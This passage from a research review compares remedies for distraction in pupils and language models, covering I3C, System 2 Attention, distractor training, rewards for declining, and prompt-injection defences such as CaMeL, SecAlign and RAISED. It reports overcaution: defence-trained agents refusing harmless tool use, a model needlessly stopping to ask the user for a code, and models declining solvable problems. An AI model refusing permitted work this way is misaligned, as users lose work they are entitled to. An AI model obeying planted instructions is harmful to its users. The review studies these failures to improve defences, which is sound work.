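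1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the recipe page. It writes a short program that opens the page, gets the ingredients and adds them to the shopping list.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and returns the ingredients.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks a set of security rules before it uses any tool.

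The line about five stars can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never sees it and the reading model has no way to leave a rating. In the inbox example, a security rule could stop the system from sending private messages to an address that came from an email. However, CaMeL doesn't check whether untrusted text is true, so if the site's owner added a brand of crackers to the ingredients, the crackers would still end up on the shopping list.

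*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks that the AgentDojo test plants in agents' tasks, while keeping task performance comparable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting on the same test. It calls the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest" and says this loss should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

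The loss could be much greater on tasks like the database recovery. The planning model would have to write its program without reading the file, so it couldn't know that the log needed fixing. Letting the model revise its plan after reading the note would allow text from an untrusted file to shape the agent's actions, which CaMeL was built to prevent.

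## Which remedies work for models, and do they resemble good teaching?

Teachers have tried warning pupils about odd problems, having them cross out what they don't need, giving them practice with irrelevant information and teaching them the structure of problems. Researchers have tried similar versions of most of these remedies on language models. A general instruction to ignore irrelevant information, like the one Shi and colleagues gave a GPT-3 model, helps models little, as is also true of warnings to pupils.

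### Finding the irrelevant parts before solving

That instruction doesn't tell the model which information is irrelevant. Wu, Shen and Jiang (2024), in *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions*, describe a method called I3C that does. In one of their examples, Steve is 5 feet 6 inches tall and grows 6 inches, Mary is 5 feet tall, and the solver has to give Steve's height in inches, which is 72. I3C has three steps:

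1. A small language model scores how similar each statement is to the question and to the other statements. Any statement with a low score becomes a suspect. In this problem the suspects are Mary's height and, wrongly, the 6 inches that Steve grows.
2. The main model reads the problem and judges whether each suspect is relevant, which gives it a chance to clear the 6 inches.
3. The main model solves the problem with these verdicts in its context and an instruction to ignore the irrelevant statements.

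With I3C, GPT-3.5 Turbo improved from 87.0% to 92.7% on two-step GSM-IC problems and from 82.0% to 88.6% on longer ones. But it improved from 90.3% to 97.8% on SingleEq, a collection that Wu and colleagues say contains no irrelevant statements. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than ignoring distractors, perhaps from considering each statement before calculating.

Solved examples helped about as much. Wu and colleagues picked eight problems whose statements seemed least related to their questions and showed the model the solutions. Accuracy on the same two sets was 92.7% and 89.5% without the verdicts, and 96.0% and 94.1% with them.

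Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, have the model rewrite the problem with only the relevant text and the question, then answer from the rewritten version. In one problem, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, and Mary has three times as many and then adds 10 more. An extra sentence about Max's books led Llama 2 70B to answer 328. After rewriting the problem without Max, the model gave the correct answer, 25.

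On GSM-IC problems with on-topic distractors, this raised the model's accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%. With randomly chosen distractors, the gain was about 12 points. Telling the same model to ignore irrelevant sentences brought no consistent improvement.

Both methods take extra computation. I3C separately checks each possibly irrelevant statement, though it was two to four times faster than solving each problem ten times and taking the most common answer, a method that was about as accurate. System 2 Attention has to copy out everything it keeps, so it can take a lot of computation when most of a long text is relevant. Weaker models also sometimes cut the copy short.

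The two papers disagree about whether to delete the suspect text. When Wu and colleagues deleted the statements that the model had judged irrelevant, accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower than when they kept the statements and told the model to ignore them. They explain that some of the deleted statements were useful. Weston and Sukhbaatar found the opposite on trivia questions in which the user also suggested or rejected an answer. The model got 80.3% right when it saw only the rewritten question, and 74.5% when it could also see the original.

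The difference may depend on whether the task needs the text that is removed. A trivia question still makes sense without the user's guess, but a word problem can't be solved without a necessary number. Files in an agent's workspace are more like word problems, because they contain cues the agent may need.

More recent work mostly trains the model to handle distractors itself. Rewriting is still used in prompt-injection filters such as SIC and in context engineering, where a language model organises the material for use in another call. *Lost in the Noise* tested three context-engineering methods and found little benefit, because the organising model was also prone to distraction.

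### Practice with distractors

The clearest evidence about practice comes from GSM-DC, a test that Yang and colleagues built to control the number of distractors exactly. Each problem starts as a graph in which every point is a quantity and every arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. In a simplified version of one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 supermarkets, the Science Park has one more market than the Arts Campus has supermarkets, and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has markets. The solver follows the arrows from 3 to 4 to 16 to find the number of meat markets.

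A program then adds quantities that the answer doesn't need. One might be the number of seafood shops, defined as the sum of the other three quantities. Nothing in the solution depends on this number, so the right answer stays the same. The program then turns the graph into sentences and mixes the distractors in with the rest.

Because the program has the correct path, it can grade each step of a solution as well as the final answer. A solution passes on path accuracy if it uses every necessary quantity and no others. It passes on step accuracy only if every equation is also correct.

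Yang and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 15 distractors. On five-step problems, GPT-4.1's step accuracy fell from 26% with one distractor to 2% with fifteen, and Grok-3 Beta's fell from 43% to 19%. Scores were low even with one distractor, partly because the marking was strict and the problems used an unusual arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after dividing by 5, so 16 becomes 1. The models' final answers were right more often than their steps.

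Distractors hurt accuracy more in longer problems. Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as roughly proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors. For Grok-3 Beta, they put δ at about 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step ones. The five-step figure can't fit the step scores. Grok already failed 57% of five-step problems with one distractor, and going to 15 would multiply that rate by 15^0.49, or about 3.8, which would put it above 100%.

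They then trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps. Different copies of the model were trained on clean problems or on problems with few, more or many distractors. The table shows their step accuracy on new problems of the same lengths as in training and on longer problems of 16 to 22 steps.

| Practice problems | Familiar length, distractors | Longer, distractors | Familiar length, clean | Longer, clean |
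|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 35.9 | 13.2 | 82.0 | 17.1 |
| Few distractors | 64.8 | 6.9 | 67.3 | 7.1 |
| More distractors | 65.8 | 7.2 | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Many distractors | 78.0 | 18.6 | 82.3 | 19.9 |
| Mixture of the three | 73.2 | 15.3 | 78.1 | 15.6 |

Practice with many distractors more than doubled the model's accuracy on cluttered problems of familiar length and didn't lower its accuracy on clean ones. In Swanson's trial, every problem that the children practised alone had something to cross out, so they might have learned to discard information even from problems that contained only what they needed. This model, at least, didn't learn to do that.

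The results for lighter practice are harder to explain. Practice with few distractors lowered accuracy on clean problems of familiar length by about 15 points and more than halved it on longer ones. Yet the problems with 11 or more steps in this lighter practice contained no distractors, so they should have prepared the model for long, clean problems about as well as clean practice did. The paper gives only one result for each kind of practice, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

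Little of the benefit carried over to longer problems. Accuracy on those with distractors rose by 5 points, but accuracy on clean ones rose by about half as much, so part of the gain may come from the model getting better at long problems in general. The longer problems also used the same sentence patterns and type of distractor as the practice problems. Yang and colleagues didn't test the trained model on a tempting remark like the one about small kiwis.

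Another remedy was to check each step. The model proposed several possible next steps, and a second model scored them and kept only the best. The second model was trained on solutions in which a program had marked the first mistake and everything after it as wrong. For the model already trained on many distractors, checking raised accuracy on longer cluttered problems from 18.6% to 24.2%, but on familiar lengths only from 78.0% to 79.5%.

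### Rewarding models for using the right text

Larger models also benefit from practice. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that four open reasoning models improved on every test after training on examples with distractors. Imitating good responses helped more than learning to prefer good responses to bad ones. But in *Lost in the Noise*, training on worked answers lowered Qwen3 4B's score. Imitation may therefore help only when the examples show how to handle the right kind of distractor.

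Training with rewards lets a model find its own way of answering. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train Qwen3 8B on 2,000 texts that the user wanted translated, polished or otherwise processed. Each text contained three stray instructions of the kind people leave in documents, such as "Output as JSON". The model received a fifth of the reward for doing the task, a fifth for each stray instruction it ignored and a fifth for keeping the right format.

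In training, the user's request and the text always arrived in one message. The model's pass rate in that format rose from 54.0% to 66.0%. The gains carried over unevenly to formats not used in training. The pass rate rose from 60.0% to 75.5% when the request came from the application's own instructions, but only from 63.4% to 66.3% when the text came a turn before the request. Scores on two general tests of instruction following rose slightly.

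But the training texts contained only instructions that a model should ignore, so it could have scored perfectly by ignoring all of them. The general tests wouldn't reveal this, because they measure how well a model follows the user's instructions. An agent trained this way might also ignore the note about the damaged database log.

Rewarding a model for picking out useful evidence avoids that shortcut, since the model has to find relevant information as well as ignore distractions. In *Lost in the Noise*, such a reward improved on the results of a reward for correct answers by about 2 points. *LongR* (2026) rewards models for consulting useful passages in long documents. When the researchers hid one relevant fact in a long text, the model trained this way cited irrelevant passages about as often as a model rewarded only for correct answers. Using relevant passages and ignoring irrelevant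 ones may therefore be partly separate skills.

### Learning to ask or decline

Pupils who believe that every problem has an answer need to learn that they are allowed to say "you can't tell". The same seems true of models trained only on solvable problems. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, rewarding Qwen3 8B only for correct answers raised its score on GSM8K from 83.7% to 93.9% but lowered its score for handling incomplete problems from 22.8 to 8.7.

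The paper's remedy gives the model 1 point for asking for the missing fact, 0.6 for an answer that depends on the unknown quantity and 0.3 for declining. The model loses 0.3 for openly assuming a value and a full point for silently making one up. This raised the score on incomplete problems to 51.7, with similar gains on two collections built by other researchers. Accuracy on GSM8K was 91.5%. The test used the same categories as the reward, which probably favours this method over those that only teach a model to decline.

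The proportion of incomplete problems matters. The next table comes from shorter training runs with 10,000 problems.

| Incomplete problems in training | Score on incomplete problems | GSM8K accuracy | Competition mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5 | 63.3 |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1 | 52.6 |

When half the training problems were incomplete, the model scored about 10 points lower on both ordinary tests than when 10% were. It may have started treating complete problems as incomplete, but it had also trained on far fewer solvable problems, which could also explain the drop.

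A model that learns to decline one kind of question may not decline another. *TIAR* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a method called R-Tuning, declined 96% of questions whose answers nobody knows, but only 61% of unanswerable word problems and 46% of questions with a false premise. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small model to decline and then name what is missing or ask about it, which at least lets a user see whether the refusal is reasonable.

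### How do these compare with teaching?

The table pairs each teaching remedy with the closest remedy for models. The pairings are based only on resemblance, because no experiment has tested whether the paired remedies work for the same reason.

| Teaching remedy | Nearest model remedy | Evidence from learners | Evidence from models | Does the gain transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Instruction to ignore irrelevant text | Little effect on problematic problems; untested on extra numbers | Small gain for one model, no consistent gain for another | Learners: unknown. Models: not reliably |
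| Crossing out | I3C and System 2 Attention | Marking routine helped; crossing out untested alone | About 6 to 12 points on GSM-IC | Learners: unknown. Models: I3C helped on eight collections |
| Practice with distractors | Training on cluttered problems | Untested alone | Large gains on similar problems | Learners: unknown. Models: partly, to longer problems and new formats |
| Restating relevant and irrelevant sentences | Reward for useful evidence | No clear benefit | About 2 points beyond a reward for correct answers | Unknown for both |
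| Lessons that welcome objections | Reward for asking or declining | One class gave more realistic answers | Large gains on incomplete problems | Learners: yes, in that class. Models: yes, to similar collections |
| Schema instruction | Teaching agents to recognise kinds of task (**untested**) | Large gains on closely matched tests | **None** | Learners: little among young pupils. Models: **untested** |

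The best-supported remedies for models and pupils differ. Practice with distractors has the clearest evidence in models, but no trial has tested it on its own in pupils. Schema instruction has the most evidence in pupils, but no experiment seems to have tried an equivalent with agents.

Such an equivalent might teach an agent that recovering a database always involves finding out what is damaged, what the complete data should contain and where a backup might be. The agent would write down these questions before opening any files, then look for text that answers them. The note about the log would answer one of them, but the line about the kernel version wouldn't help with any. The structured record in SKILL.state also has fixed places for information, but the agent never had to recognise what kind of task it faced.

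In GSM-DC, describing a problem's structure in the prompt was not enough to keep GPT-4.1 from being distracted. The prompts for all six models included five solved examples and a background section that set out how the relevant quantities depended on one another, yet GPT-4.1 fell to 2% with fifteen distractors. There was no comparison without the background section, so how much it helped is unknown.

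A schema could also make an agent too rigid. If the database had an unusual fault that didn't fit any of the schema's gaps, the agent might overlook the one note that explained it.

### When a model learns to ignore too much

Rewards for declining show how easily a model can overcorrect. Suppose a correct answer earns r points, a wrong one earns nothing, and "I don't know" always earns b. If the model answers correctly with probability p, answering earns more on average when

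p × r > b

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this rule on a small model that got 70% of its answers to school mathematics problems right. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the rule favours answering when "I don't know" earns 0.5 and declining when it earns 0.8. All the problems had answers, but when the reward for declining was too high, the model ended up attempting at most a fifth of them. Training on one problem also changes how a model responds to others, so it can start declining problems it could have solved.

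*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains one model with five different rewards for declining, from 0 to 0.8, so that the model can learn to be more or less cautious depending on the reward.

Training against prompt injection can have a similar drawback for agents. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, gave 97 harmless tasks to agents built on small open models. Llama 3 8B produced a valid first action 97% of the time before defence training. After training with SecAlign, the rate fell to 53%, mostly because the model refused to use its tools, even though it had not yet read any outside text that could contain an injection.

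The method lowered one model's task completion rate from 87% to 64%, and Mistral 7B's from 51% to 1%. Such drops aren't inevitable, since the newer Llama 3.1 completed 86% of tasks with Meta's version of SecAlign.

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, describe a subtler failure in a model trained to resist planted instructions. A user asks an agent to change a password without further help. The website sends a verification code, which the agent can look up with its tools. The original model finds the code and changes the password, but the trained model stops and asks the user for the code.

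Dhouib and colleagues blame one-sided training, which repeatedly discourages the model from following instructions in tool outputs but gives it few examples in which it should follow them.

In their remedy, the original model generates tasks that can't be completed without acting on guidance in a tool output, and then solves them. It also writes instructions that the researchers plant in some of those outputs. The researchers then train a copy of the model to respond as the original did to the clean version, whether or not the planted instructions are there. The copy is therefore trained to follow the useful guidance and ignore the planted instructions in the same task.

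On AgentDojo, this defence lowered the success rate of attacks on a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. The model completed 80.5% of tasks under attack, up from 64.0%, and lost only 1 point on tasks without attacks. With an earlier defence, SecAlign++, the model was as resistant but lost 7 points.

Of these methods, this one comes closest to teaching a model to tell a cue from a distractor. However, the attacks in the evaluation didn't adapt to the model. The model also wrote the planted instructions used in training without seeing the user's request, so they would seldom have been tailored to the task, unlike the most tempting distractors in the Task Alignment Benchmark.
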